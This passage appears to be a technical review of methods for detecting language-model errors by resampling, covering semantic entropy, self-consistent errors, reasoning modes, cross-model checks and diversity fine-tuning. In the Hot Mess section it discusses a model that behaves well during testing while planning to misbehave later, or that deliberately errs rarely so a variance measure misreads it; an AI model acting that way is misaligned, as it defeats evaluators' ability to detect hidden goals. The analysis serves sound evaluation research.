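Even with perfect grouping, questions with several good answers cause the same problem for semantic entropy as for agreement. A model that names three desert animals equally often has an entropy of 1.10, the same as one that spreads its guesses evenly over three wrong answers. Farquhar and colleagues don't separate *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge, from *aleatoric* uncertainty, the variation that remains when the model knows the possible answers.

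Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *To Believe or Not to Believe Your LLM*, tried to do so by putting one of the model's answers into the prompt and asking the question again. If a model knows about desert animals, telling it that one answer is a camel shouldn't much change how often it says scorpion. If it is guessing, it tends to repeat whatever answer the prompt contains. They measure this influence with *mutual information*, which is zero when the first answer a has no effect on the second answer b:

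I = Σ p(a, b) × ln[p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b))]

Suppose a model divides its first answers evenly between two options, which gives an entropy of 0.69. If its second answers also divide evenly, whatever the first answer was, the mutual information is 0. If the model repeats its first answer 90 percent of the time, the mutual information is 0.37. In tests with Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, the method did about as well as semantic entropy on ordinary trivia questions, and better when the test also included many questions with several right answers.

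The method assumes that a model is hard to sway when it knows the answer. A model that readily goes along with suggestions in its prompt would look uncertain about facts that it normally gets right. When the tester controls the questions, rewriting them so that each has only one good answer is simpler and also helps other detectors.

### Errors in the grouping

An entailment model makes mistakes, and these distort the entropy. If it treats two answers with the same meaning as different, the entropy rises and may cause a false alarm. It can also treat answers with different meanings as the same, which lowers the entropy and may leave a confabulation undetected.

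Kuhn and colleagues checked their entailment model, a classifier with 1.5 billion parameters, against 300 answers that they had labeled by hand. It was right 92.7 percent of the time on trivia questions and 95.5 percent on questions about a conversation. Grouping ten draws takes at least nine decisions. If the model recognized matching answers 92.7 percent of the time and its mistakes were independent, it would put ten matching draws in one group only about half the time (0.927 to the power 9). One stray draw raises the entropy from 0 to 0.33. Real mistakes probably cluster on difficult wordings, so the grouping would fail more often on some questions than on others. A tester who raises an alarm at any entropy above zero will therefore get false alarms from grouping mistakes alone.

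The best entailment model also depends on the task. Farquhar and colleagues chose GPT-3.5 for sentence-length answers because it agreed well with human raters, but a smaller classifier worked better on the biography claims. Li and colleagues used a different classifier because they couldn't run the usual one on their system. Two studies that report semantic entropy may therefore have measured somewhat different things, and a threshold from one may not work for the other.

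Both the model and the tools that compare its answers tend to be weaker in languages with less training text. Datta and colleagues tested semantic entropy in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu with Mistral models of 7 and 24 billion parameters and Llama models of 8 and 70 billion. They compared answers using LaBSE, a multilingual program that turns each answer into a list of numbers, instead of an entailment model, and grouped answers whose numbers were close enough. The table gives averages over the four models for questions about capitals.

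| Language | Answers right | AUROC of semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| English | 77% | 0.71 |
| German | 64% | 0.64 |
| Hindi | 32% | 0.59 |
| Bengali | 28% | 0.61 |
| Urdu | 26% | 0.59 |

Detection got worse in the other languages, but accuracy fell much further. The drop in detection varied by subject. On questions about official languages, the AUROC was 0.68 in English and between 0.66 and 0.69 in the other four languages.

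Some of the decline on capitals may come from the grading. Datta and colleagues marked an answer right if it contained the reference answer as an exact string. In hand checks, this rule was correct more than 95 percent of the time in English and more than 88 percent in the other languages, where names often have several spellings. For example, a correct Bengali answer was marked wrong because the model had spelled Kingstown differently. Such grading errors lower a detector's score when it correctly treats the answer as reliable.

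AUROC doesn't depend on how many answers are wrong, so a detector with the same AUROC in every language would still leave users with very different risks of accepting a wrong answer. In Urdu, where the AUROC was 0.59 and only 26 percent of the answers were right, someone who kept the more consistent half of the answers would probably still keep mostly wrong ones.

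## Errors that repeat in every draw

Resampling cannot detect an error that a model repeats in every draw. How much this matters depends on how common such errors are and whether they become rarer as models improve.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, counted these errors with a strict test. They recorded a model's answer at temperature zero, then took 15 more draws at temperature 0.5. They called a wrong first answer a self-consistent error if all 15 draws had the same meaning, and an inconsistent error if any draw differed. An entailment model decided whether two answers meant the same thing, as in semantic entropy.

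The study tested nine models on trivia and science questions: Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. Suppose a small model makes 20 inconsistent and 5 self-consistent errors per 100 questions, and a larger one makes 8 and 5. The larger model makes about half as many errors, but the share of errors that resampling misses rises from 20 to 38 percent. All nine models date from 2024, so the trend may not hold for today's most capable models.

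The count also depends on the temperature. If a model gives a single-token wrong answer 90 percent of the time at temperature 1 and the right answer otherwise, 15 draws will all repeat the wrong answer 21 percent of the time. At temperature 0.5, the wrong answer's share rises to 98.8 percent, and all 15 draws will repeat it about 83 percent of the time.

Tan and colleagues suggest that self-consistent errors may come from common misconceptions in the training text or from biases that later training introduces, but they didn't test either idea. Misconceptions that all models learn probably aren't the whole explanation. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 percent of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, although this may be because the larger model answered more of them correctly.

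### How detectors score them

To compare detectors fairly, Tan and colleagues built two test sets for each model. One combined right answers with self-consistent errors, and the other combined right answers with the same number of inconsistent errors. The table gives the AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B on the science questions.

| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
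| Token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| P(True), the model's judgment of its own answer | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Classifier trained on internal states | 0.92 | 0.79 |

Semantic entropy's AUROC fell largely because of how Tan and colleagues chose the errors. If every error has zero entropy, each one ties with the right answers that are also unanimous and ranks as more trustworthy than the right answers that vary. The AUROC is then half the share of right answers that are unanimous, so it would be 0.46 if that share were 92 percent. Across four models and both sets of questions, the measured values ranged from 0.36 to 0.54.

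The other three detectors also got worse, which is more surprising because they don't compare draws. The classifier did best on self-consistent errors, which suggests that a model's internal states contain some information about these errors that is missing from its answers. But the classifier needs labeled examples, and its AUROC fell to 0.73 when Tan and colleagues trained it on the trivia questions instead. They got better results by adding information from a second model.

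### Turning reasoning on and off

The models in that study answered without a built-in reasoning mode, whereas most current frontier models reason before answering. Comparing a reasoning model with a different model can't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the two usually also differ in size and training. Qwen3, a family of open-weight models, avoids this problem because users can turn reasoning on or off without changing the weights.

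Althoubi ran the 8- and 32-billion-parameter versions both ways on 1,171 problems, with eight draws per problem at temperature 0.6. The study also included four other models, for a total of 74,944 draws, half of them from Qwen3. Its main measure is the *collision index*, the probability that two randomly chosen wrong answers to the same problem match:

C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

Here n is the number of wrong draws on a problem and nₐ is the number that give a particular wrong answer a. Suppose two of eight draws are right, four give the wrong answer 12, and the other two give 15 and 18. The index is (4 × 3) / (6 × 5) = 0.4, and 12 wins the vote four to two. If the six wrong draws had all been different, the index would be 0 and the right answer would win with only two votes.

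The table shows the average index for each problem set. The first three sets contain mathematics problems with open-ended answers. GPQA Diamond has four options per question, and MMLU-Pro has ten.

| Problem set | 8B, reasoning off | 8B, reasoning on | 32B, reasoning off | 32B, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| AIME | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| AMC | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
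| GPQA Diamond | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.77 |

The index rose in all ten comparisons. If reasoning made no difference and the comparisons were independent, the chance of ten rises would be 1 in 1,024. The comparisons aren't fully independent, because models of both sizes answered the same problems. Four of the ten differences have 95 percent intervals that include zero, so the evidence comes from the consistent direction more than from any single result.

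Another possible explanation is that reasoning solves many problems and leaves those with an especially tempting wrong answer. On MATH-500, the smaller model gave at least two wrong answers on 117 problems with reasoning off, but on only 25 with it on. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison using only problems on which both modes gave at least two wrong answers. The index still rose in all nine comparisons that had enough problems, with a median rise of 0.124, compared with 0.133 before.

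Althoubi also reports that reasoning roughly halved the number of different answers on the open-ended problems. This is weaker evidence, since a model that makes fewer errors will usually produce fewer different answers even if its errors are no more alike.

### Why voting still works

Matching errors should make voting less effective, but reasoning also leaves fewer problems on which they can outvote the right answer. Althoubi found that the share of problems on which fewer than half the draws were right fell in all ten comparisons, from an average of 36.9 percent with reasoning off to 13.6 percent with it on.

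On MATH-500, a vote of eight raised accuracy by 1.1 percentage points for the four models with reasoning and by 3.5 points for the four without (counting each Qwen3 model once in each mode). The reasoning models gained less because they had fewer errors to correct. Voting removed about a quarter of the errors in each group. On the other four problem sets, it removed 16 percent of errors with reasoning and 9 percent without.

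When only a minority of draws were right, the vote seemed to work less well with reasoning on. For the smaller Qwen3 model, the right answer won on 6.7 percent of these problems with reasoning on and 13.0 percent with it off. For the larger model, the figures were 14.9 and 20.1 percent. These problems were too few to rule out chance.

Agreement also detected errors slightly less well with reasoning on. For the smaller model, its AUROC fell from 0.952 to 0.918 on MATH-500 and from 0.869 to 0.805 on the other problem sets combined. The larger model showed similar falls. However, agreement worked better without reasoning for only three of the five sets.

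### Weighting votes by confidence

If wrong answers match, weighting votes by confidence might help the right answer win. Suppose three draws give 12 with a confidence of 0.6 each, and two give 15 with 0.95 each. 12 wins a plain vote, but 15 wins the weighted vote by 1.9 to 1.8.

Althoubi tried seven ways of setting the weights, using signals such as token probabilities, the length of the output and the number of hedging words. With eight models and five problem sets, this made 280 tests. After correction for the number of tests, none showed a significant improvement over a plain vote. Even before correction, only five had a p-value below 0.05, when about 14 would be expected by chance.

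The weighted and plain votes gave the same result in 98.5 percent of cases, and when they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3 percent of the time. Weighting may have a very small benefit, since the average gain on MATH-500 was 0.15 percentage points.

No weighting can help when every draw gives the same wrong answer, because there is no other answer to favor. A confidence signal can also favor wrong answers. In a formula Althoubi fitted to combine six signals for the smaller Qwen3 model, a higher probability on the final answer counted as evidence for that answer when reasoning was off, but against it when reasoning was on. Althoubi's explanation, which fits Bahuguna's results, is that the reasoning has already settled the answer, so the probability reflects only how firmly it was settled. The larger model showed no such reversal, so a user would have to check for each model whether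 a higher probability indicates a right or a wrong answer.

### How much a fixed preference explains

Draws may agree on a wrong answer because each one has a high chance of giving it. They may also agree because something they share, such as the prompt's wording, made that answer more likely than usual. Zhang and colleagues measured how much of this agreement the first explanation accounts for, using the GPT-4.1 answers from Ding's classroom audit.

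For each question, they left out one set of 50 draws and used the other sets to estimate how often the model gave each answer. They then simulated sets of 50 independent draws with those probabilities, kept the ones whose most common answer was wrong, and compared their agreement with that of the real sets. For example, if the model gives a particular wrong answer 60 percent of the time in the other sets, the simulated sets will have an agreement of about 0.6. If the real set has an agreement of 0.8, a fixed preference explains 75 percent (0.6/0.8) of that agreement.

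Across the GPT-4.1 models, a fixed preference explained 81 to 93 percent of the agreement on GPQA and 59 to 78 percent on AIME. Simulations that spread the wrong draws evenly over the wrong answers explained only 34 to 55 percent. The models therefore returned to particular wrong answers across different students' sets.

Zhang and colleagues then collected new draws from five open-weight models: Qwen3.5 9B and 122B, Qwen3.8 27B, and Gemma 4 26B and 31B. They used one prompt format and took four sets of 32 draws per question. This time a fixed preference explained nearly all the agreement on both tests.

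We should expect that result because separate calls with the same prompt and settings are independent, so their agreement depends only on the probabilities of the answers. The unexplained agreement in the GPT-4.1 data therefore probably comes from something that differed between students, such as their prompts or the model version. Consistent with this, a simulation that let the preference vary from set to set more than accounted for the unexplained agreement on AIME. Zhang and colleagues are more cautious because the two datasets differ in both their models and collection methods.

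### Errors that follow from earlier errors

In a long answer, the model can also repeat a false claim across draws because of what it has already written. If a biography names the wrong university, draws that continue from that point may agree on a degree the person never earned.

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured semantic entropy on false claims in long answers from four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Entropy was 28 to 34 percent lower for false claims that directly followed another false claim than for the first in a run. With the 8B model, it fell from 0.255 to 0.167 nats. There were also nearly four times as many of these later claims as first ones (10,900 compared with 2,858). These averages cover only false claims, and a detector's AUROC also depends on the entropy of the true ones.

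False claims tended to follow other false claims, especially with larger models. With the 8B model, a claim was 1.71 times as likely to be false after a false claim as after a true one, compared with 1.08 times for the 0.6B model. Difficult topics, on which a model gets many things wrong anyway, may explain some of this, but the pattern held when Chakrabarti used only answers that mixed true and false claims.

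The paper's title misleadingly suggests that larger models are less reliable. On one benchmark, the 32B model's error rate rose faster over the course of an answer than the 0.6B model's, but the 32B model was still much more accurate at the end. Its error rate rose from 11 percent to about 28 percent, a relative increase of 153 percent, while the 0.6B model's rose from 63 percent to about 72 percent, a relative increase of 14 percent.

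Testers can reduce this problem by asking about each claim in a new prompt that leaves out the preceding text.

### Variance as a share of error

The studies above suggest that errors become more consistent as models get larger or begin to reason. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, seem to find the opposite. They wanted to know whether advanced AI is more likely to fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal or by behaving inconsistently, so they split each model's error into two parts:

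error = bias² + variance

*Bias* is the distance between the model's average answer and the right answer. *Variance* measures how far individual draws fall from that average. *Error-incoherence* is variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model makes the same error every time and approaches 1 if nearly all the error comes from variance. Unlike the reliability of a test, it can't be calculated without the right answers.

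Suppose a question has four options and A is right. We can write each answer as four numbers, with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others. If the model picks A in 40 percent of draws and B in 60 percent, its average answer is (0.4, 0.6, 0, 0). The squared bias is the squared distance from this average to the right answer, (1, 0, 0, 0), which is 0.6² + 0.6² = 0.72. The average squared distance of the draws from their average is 0.48. Error-incoherence is 0.48 / (0.72 + 0.48) = 0.40. The table compares error-incoherence with the collision index for several patterns of answers.

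| How the draws divide (A is right) | Error rate | Error-incoherence | Collision index |
|---|---|---|---|
| B 100% | 100% | 0 | 1 |
| A 40%, B 60% | 60% | 0.40 | 1 |
| A 40%, B 20%, C 20%, D 20% | 60% | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| A 90%, B 10% | 10% | 0.90 | 1 |

When a model's wrong answers to a question are all the same, error-incoherence is 1 minus the error rate. The last pattern therefore counts as highly incoherent even though its errors are identical.

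### Longer reasoning and larger models

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family in the summer of 2025. The tasks included GPQA, MMLU, repairs to real software, and questions about safety-relevant behavior. They took at least 30 draws per question. On GPQA and MMLU they also varied the worked examples in the prompt, so the variance there includes the effects of both the prompt and the random seed. Their main results measure distance differently from the example above, but they report the same overall pattern with squared distances.

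Error-incoherence was higher on questions where the models reasoned for longer. Harder questions tend to need more reasoning, so a second comparison looked at draws on the same question. The half of each question's draws with longer reasoning had higher error-incoherence than the half with shorter reasoning, despite similar accuracy.

That comparison controls for the question's average difficulty, but it doesn't show that longer reasoning causes inconsistency. A model may reason for longer when it is already wavering between answers. Long arguments may also be able to justify more of the options than short ones can, in which case the pattern would come from the questions. When Hägele and colleagues used the models' settings to allow more reasoning, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

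The results for model size were mixed. As the Qwen3 models got larger, their error-incoherence fell on easy MMLU questions. On the hardest questions it stayed level or rose, though the trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the minimum of a mathematical function. As these models got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, so variance made up more of the remaining error.

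They also tested how much averaging helps, using 320 draws per GPQA question from o4-mini. Averaging several draws reduced the variance in proportion to the number of draws and left the bias unchanged, as reliability theory predicts. Averaging is harder to use when a model acts in the world, because many actions can't be undone and retried.

### Objections to the Hot Mess study

Hägele and colleagues concluded that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a goal nobody intended. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objects that their measure, error-incoherence, can't support this conclusion. The measure is a ratio, so a model can score very high while making almost no errors, and a broken model that always gives the same answer scores as perfectly coherent. Neither score shows whether a model would pursue a harmful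 goal.

RobertM also argues that the paper gave too much weight to the few results in which larger models were more incoherent. For Google's Gemma 3 models, for example, error-incoherence fell with size in four of five groups of questions. In the imitation experiment, small models had high bias because they couldn't do the task, which is different from having the wrong goal.

In a reply to the critique, one of the paper's authors agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing had overstated the implications. Hägele and colleagues then revised their blog post to describe the relationship between model intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent. They still call the link between error-incoherence and longer reasoning and action their most robust finding.

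The disagreement about deception remains. RobertM says the paper assumes away models that behave well during testing while planning to misbehave later. Sohl-Dickstein, another of the paper's authors, replies that such a model would count as biased, because it would consistently cause an outcome people don't want.

That reply works only if the model misbehaves consistently during the test. If it behaves well throughout, there is no error to divide into bias and variance. If a prompt has one right and one wrong outcome and the model deliberately produces the wrong one in 1 percent of draws, its error-incoherence is 0.99, so the measure would classify a rare but deliberate act as almost pure inconsistency. Low bias on questions with known answers is therefore weak evidence about hidden goals.

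### Whether the two findings conflict

Althoubi found that reasoning makes wrong answers match more often, while Hägele and colleagues found that longer reasoning goes with more variable errors. Part of the apparent conflict comes from the measures. Error-incoherence counts switching between right and wrong answers as variation, but the collision index ignores right answers. If turning on reasoning changes a model's answers from the third pattern in the table above to the fourth, error-incoherence rises from 0.60 to 0.90 and the collision index rises from 0.33 to 1.

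When Hägele and colleagues split the draws on each question by length, the longer half had higher error-incoherence but similar accuracy, so a lower error rate can't explain this difference. Wrong answers in the longer half may really have matched less often, or the errors may have been spread over more questions.

But the two studies also differ in that Althoubi compared reasoning with no reasoning, while Hägele and colleagues compared longer reasoning with shorter. Turning reasoning on could make wrong answers more alike, even if they become more varied in unusually long attempts. Althoubi cites an experiment by Ghosal and colleagues that fits this account, in which forcing a model to continue past its natural stopping point made its answers more varied and less accurate. The slight fall in error-incoherence with larger reasoning allowances also suggests that allowing longer reasoning has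 a different effect from an unusually long attempt.

Neither study reports the other's measure, so the explanation is still untested. Researchers could test it by using the individual answers that Althoubi released to calculate error-incoherence separately for short and long draws.

The results support some practical conclusions for models like these. With reasoning on, a single answer is more likely to be right, but a match between two draws is weaker evidence of correctness, because two wrong draws are more likely to match. When the reasoning is unusually long, the answers are more likely to vary, so it makes sense to take more draws. Even if all the draws agree, the user needs evidence from outside that set to rule out a self-consistent error.

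## Changing the wording or the model to expose repeated errors

Following reliability theory, a tester can try to expose errors that repeat in every draw by changing a facet (a condition of measurement) on which the error depends, such as the wording or the model. A developer can also retrain the model so that its wrong answers vary.

### Asking the question another way

In a rewording test, the tester writes several versions of a question that mean the same thing and add no hints, asks the model each one, and compares the answers as in ordinary resampling.

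In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) studied how many errors such changes can correct. They asked two small open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, short factual questions. When a model answered incorrectly, they retried the question with up to 30 paraphrases, three instructions to answer briefly, and five sampling settings. At least one combination produced the right answer for 62 percent of the errors. For another 36 percent, every combination produced a wrong answer with no sign of doubt. In the remaining 2 percent, the model never answered correctly but expressed uncertainty at least once.

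The study calls the errors that some version corrects "semantic illusions" and the ones that persist in every version "confabulations". This is roughly the reverse of Farquhar and colleagues' usage, in which a confabulation is a wrong answer that changes from draw to draw. The two senses overlap when, for example, a model guesses a different wrong birthday each time, because the 2026 definition requires only that every answer be wrong.

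The 62 percent is therefore not a detection rate. Some of the surviving errors probably changed from one wording to the next, which would have warned a user even though no answer was right. But ordinary resampling would have exposed some of the corrected errors, because the combinations included different sampling settings. Lucky guesses also count as corrections. A model with a 5 percent chance of guessing right has a 40 percent chance of doing so at least once in ten independent tries.

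Among the errors that at least one paraphrase corrected, the median share of paraphrases that produced the right answer was only 17 percent for Gemma and 13 percent for Llama. A vote across paraphrases would usually still choose a wrong answer, but even one paraphrase that changes the answer can reveal a possible error. If each paraphrase has an independent 13 percent chance of producing the right answer, at least one of ten will do so about 75 percent of the time. Ten also seems to be enough in practice, since Kim, Gal and colleagues found that ten paraphrases sorted the errors in much the same way as all 30.

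They also tried adding an instruction that invited the model to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain. The share of errors that survived without any sign of doubt fell from 36 to 4 percent. The instruction is easy to add to a rewording test, but the figures cover only questions the model had already got wrong, so they don't measure how often the instruction would make it express doubt about answers it gets right.

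### Having a second model read the answer

Some errors persist after rewording because they come from the model's training. A model with different training may not share them. Tan and colleagues built a *cross-model probe* because Qwen2.5-14B and Llama 3.1 70B had few self-consistent errors in common (9.6 percent overlap).

The first model answers a question as usual. A second model, the verifier, then reads the question and the answer without writing anything. One small classifier scores the first model's internal state for signs of error, another scores the verifier's, and the probe combines them:

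score = (1 − λ) × s(first model) + λ × s(verifier)

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1, and the researchers chose the value that worked best on a separate set of labeled answers. The table gives AUROCs for self-consistent errors on science questions.

| Model that answers | Its own classifier | With verifier | Its own classifier, trained on trivia | With verifier, trained on trivia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
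| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Mistral 12B | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.85 |

The verifier helped in every case. For Qwen2.5 7B, the gain was much larger when the classifiers had trained on a different subject, which is the more realistic test.

Large verifiers from a different family worked best. Llama 3.1 70B raised the AUROC for Qwen2.5 7B from 0.825 to 0.879, while a Llama model with 3 billion parameters raised it to 0.845. When Qwen2.5 72B was the verifier, the best λ was 1, so the combined score did not use the smaller model's internal state. Part of the gain from a large verifier may come from its greater knowledge, in which case a user could ask the larger model instead.

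### Comparing answers from several models

The probe needs access to both models' internal states, but another method needs only their text. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, add disagreement between models to disagreement within one. Using graded similarity scores, they define three quantities for the model under test:

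within = 1 − average similarity among the model's own answers

between = average similarity among its own answers − average similarity to other models' answers

total = within + between = 1 − average similarity to other models' answers

Suppose a model repeats the same answer, so its self-similarity is 1, and its similarity to the other models' answers is 0.4. Disagreement within the model is 0 and disagreement between models is 0.6. If its self-similarity were 0.7 instead, both would be 0.3, and the total would still be 0.6. The model's consistency cancels out of the sum, although a model that gives inconsistent answers will usually match the others less often too.

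The main experiment used five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters from the Gemma, Granite, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. It compared ten draws from one model with two draws from each of the five. The AUROCs below are averages over the five models.

| Questions | Ten draws from one model | Two draws from each of five models |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (facts that need several steps) | 0.58 | 0.73 |
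| CoQA (questions in a conversation) | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.53 | 0.56 |

Each set had only 100 questions. On CoQA the models were right at least 93 percent of the time, so that result is based on just three to seven errors per model. In a separate test on short factual questions, the method raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both models are well behind the current frontier.

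The method helped most with answers that a model repeated consistently. Among the 5 percent of answers with the least disagreement within a model, the wrong ones differed more from other models' answers than the right ones did. Some earlier systems query a second model only when the first model's sampled answers disagree, so they skip the answers for which a second model helps most.

Disagreement can also come from the other models' mistakes. Llama was the most accurate of the five on school mathematics, and comparing it with the others lowered its AUROC from 0.73 to 0.63. Questions with several right answers cause false alarms here too, and Hamidieh and colleagues blame them for the poor result on TruthfulQA. Shared misconceptions could be another reason, since TruthfulQA's questions target false beliefs common in human writing, and comparing the five models won't reveal a false belief they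 have all learned.

Hamidieh told MIT News that using models trained by different companies was the easiest way to get a suitable set and worked better than more complex approaches. How well this works depends on how much the models' errors differ.

### Errors that models share

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions, the average was 60 percent, compared with 33 percent if models picked among the wrong options at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, it was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent at random.

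Pairs of models from the same company matched more often on both leaderboards, but so did pairs of accurate models from different companies. This suggests that cross-checking may not improve as models do. In a smaller check, Ding found similar overlap between newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly. Both are right on 70, only one is right on 20, and both are wrong on 10. If they give the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time when both are wrong, they agree on 76 questions and are right on 70 of those, or 92 percent. If their wrong answers matched only a third of the time, that figure would be 95 percent. Even in the first case, comparing their answers exposes 14 of each model's 20 errors, so the comparison is well worth doing although the errors are correlated.

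The 60 percent is higher than the 9.6 percent overlap that Tan and colleagues found partly because the two figures have different denominators. Kim, Garg and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong, while Tan and colleagues counted every self-consistent error by the first model, including those where the second model was right. If the second model is wrong on 30 percent of the questions where the first model makes such errors, and 60 percent of those wrong answers match the first model's, the overlap is 18 percent. Requiring the second model to repeat the error in every draw lowers the overlap further. The multiple-choice format also makes matches more likely.

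In some subjects the overlap is greater. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 percent of questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3 percent. The best single model was right on 90.5 percent, and the vote did worse because weaker models could outvote it. When one model is clearly better than the others, it therefore makes sense to keep its answer and treat disagreement from the others as a reason to check it.

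Even a large panel of models can miss a few errors. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong, in a test of more than 12,000 questions with ten options each. If the models had chosen randomly among the wrong options, about 23 percent of them would have picked the most popular one. The actual share was usually higher, and on some questions all 37 models chose the same wrong answer.

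### Training a model to vary its answers

In *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, Li, Dai and Li (2026) instead change the model so that resampling works better. In a pilot, they sampled ten answers to each question from LLaMA3-8B-Instruct on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles. For about 12 percent of the model's hallucinations, all ten answers were identical, so semantic entropy was zero.

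They then trained models to express right answers in more ways. In the first method, a language model rewrites each reference answer several times, and another check discards any set whose meanings differ. The model then trains on all the remaining versions. The second method uses preference training to teach the model to favor a list of varied phrasings over a list of nearly identical ones.

The researchers expected this training to change only the wording of a model's answers when it has learned the correct answer, but the meaning as well when it hasn't. Two of their examples fit this expectation. When asked what electrolysis splits into oxygen and hydrogen, a model answered "Water" nine times before training, and afterward gave varied phrases that still referred to water. When asked the color of the Broncos' uniforms in Super Bowl 50, it answered "Orange" nine times before training, and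 afterward its answers included black and gold, deep blue, and silver and white. The uniforms were white, so the model was still wrong, but its answers now disagreed with each other.

At a threshold that accepted 80 percent of correct answers, the first method cut the share of hallucinations that went undetected from 33.7 to 19.0 percent on questions from Google searches, and from 30.3 to 22.4 percent on SQuAD. The training usually worked better than raising the original models' temperature.

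The training sometimes made the answers worse. On trivia, the first method lowered LLaMA3's accuracy from 69.3 to 60.8 percent. Preference training alone left accuracy nearly unchanged at 69.5 percent and raised the AUROC from 0.778 to 0.816. Some of the gains came from fine-tuning in general. On the Google questions, training LLaMA3 on single reference answers raised the AUROC from 0.676 to 0.745, almost the same as the 0.746 from preference training for diversity.

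A developer could keep the original model for answering and use the retrained copy only to detect the original's errors. The paper reports that the copy's warning signal transfers to the original model's answers, but its AUROC was lower than that of the original model's semantic entropy in five of nine combinations of model and question set.

### Costs and remaining errors

| Method | Access required | Preparation | Extra work per question |
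|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | Text from one model | Write paraphrases of each question | About ten answers |
| Comparing models | Text from several models | Choose comparable models | As few as four answers from other models |
| Cross-model probe | Internal states of two models | Train classifiers on labeled answers | The verifier reads one answer |
| Diversity training | The model's weights | Build training data and fine-tune | About nine answers |

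For someone who can see only text, comparing models often gives the most accurate error detection for the compute used. On trivia questions, one answer from each of five models gave AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.93, while 20 draws from a single model gave 0.71 to 0.84. On one graphics processor, Hamidieh and colleagues needed 392 seconds for two draws from each of five models and 244 seconds for ten draws from one, because loading each model takes time. With five processors in parallel, the five-model comparison took about 78 seconds. The probe needs less compute than either method, but users can't apply it to commercial models that hide their internal states.

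A false belief that is common in training text is the error most likely to survive all three changes. The model will state it however the user words the question, and other models will confirm it. Diversity training may only teach the model to phrase it in more ways, as it did with "Water". None of these studies tried all three changes on the same errors, so the number that would remain is unknown.

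Kim, Gal and colleagues found that giving a model outside knowledge corrected only about 20 percent of the errors that had persisted after rewording. The researchers suggest that the added material has to contain the particular fact the model lacks.

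## Setting a threshold and acting on a warning

A disagreement score only ranks answers. To act on it, someone has to choose the score at which an answer counts as suspect and decide what to do with suspect answers.

To choose a threshold, a tester needs labeled cases, ideally a few hundred questions from the intended use whose answers someone has checked against a trusted source. The tester sorts the answers from least to most suspect and tries a threshold at each point in the list. For each threshold, the tester calculates the share of answers the system would accept and the share of accepted answers that are wrong. A plot of one against the other is a *risk–coverage curve*.

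With only a few draws, many answers have the same score, which can distort the curve. In *Consistency Is Not Correction*, Sethi (2026) gives an example with four draws on each of 50 school mathematics problems. Accepting the 30 most consistent answers seemed to give 100 percent accuracy, but the cutoff fell among eight answers with the same score. A different choice among those eight could have lowered accuracy to 96.7 percent. A threshold should therefore accept or flag answers with the same score together.

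### Ten thousand answers

Suppose a model gives 10,000 answers, of which 500 are wrong. When the questions are resampled, half of the wrong answers change and half stay the same. A detector flags 80 percent of the wrong answers that change, but only 10 percent of those that stay the same. It also flags 10 percent of the right answers.

| Kind of answer | Total | Flagged | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
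| Right | 9,500 | 950 | 8,550 |
| Wrong, varying | 250 | 200 | 50 |
| Wrong, self-consistent | 250 | 25 | 225 |
| All | 10,000 | 1,175 | 8,825 |

Only 225 of the 1,175 flagged answers (19 percent) are wrong. Among the accepted answers, 275 are wrong, so the error rate falls from 5 percent to 3.1 percent. Most of the remaining errors are self-consistent.

This detector could still have a good AUROC. If the scores of right answers and varying errors follow bell curves of equal width, these flagging rates imply an AUROC of about 0.93 on the varying errors. The AUROC would be similar on a benchmark made up mostly of such errors. If self-consistent errors get the same scores as right answers, their AUROC is 0.5, and the AUROC for all 500 errors is the average of the two, 0.72.

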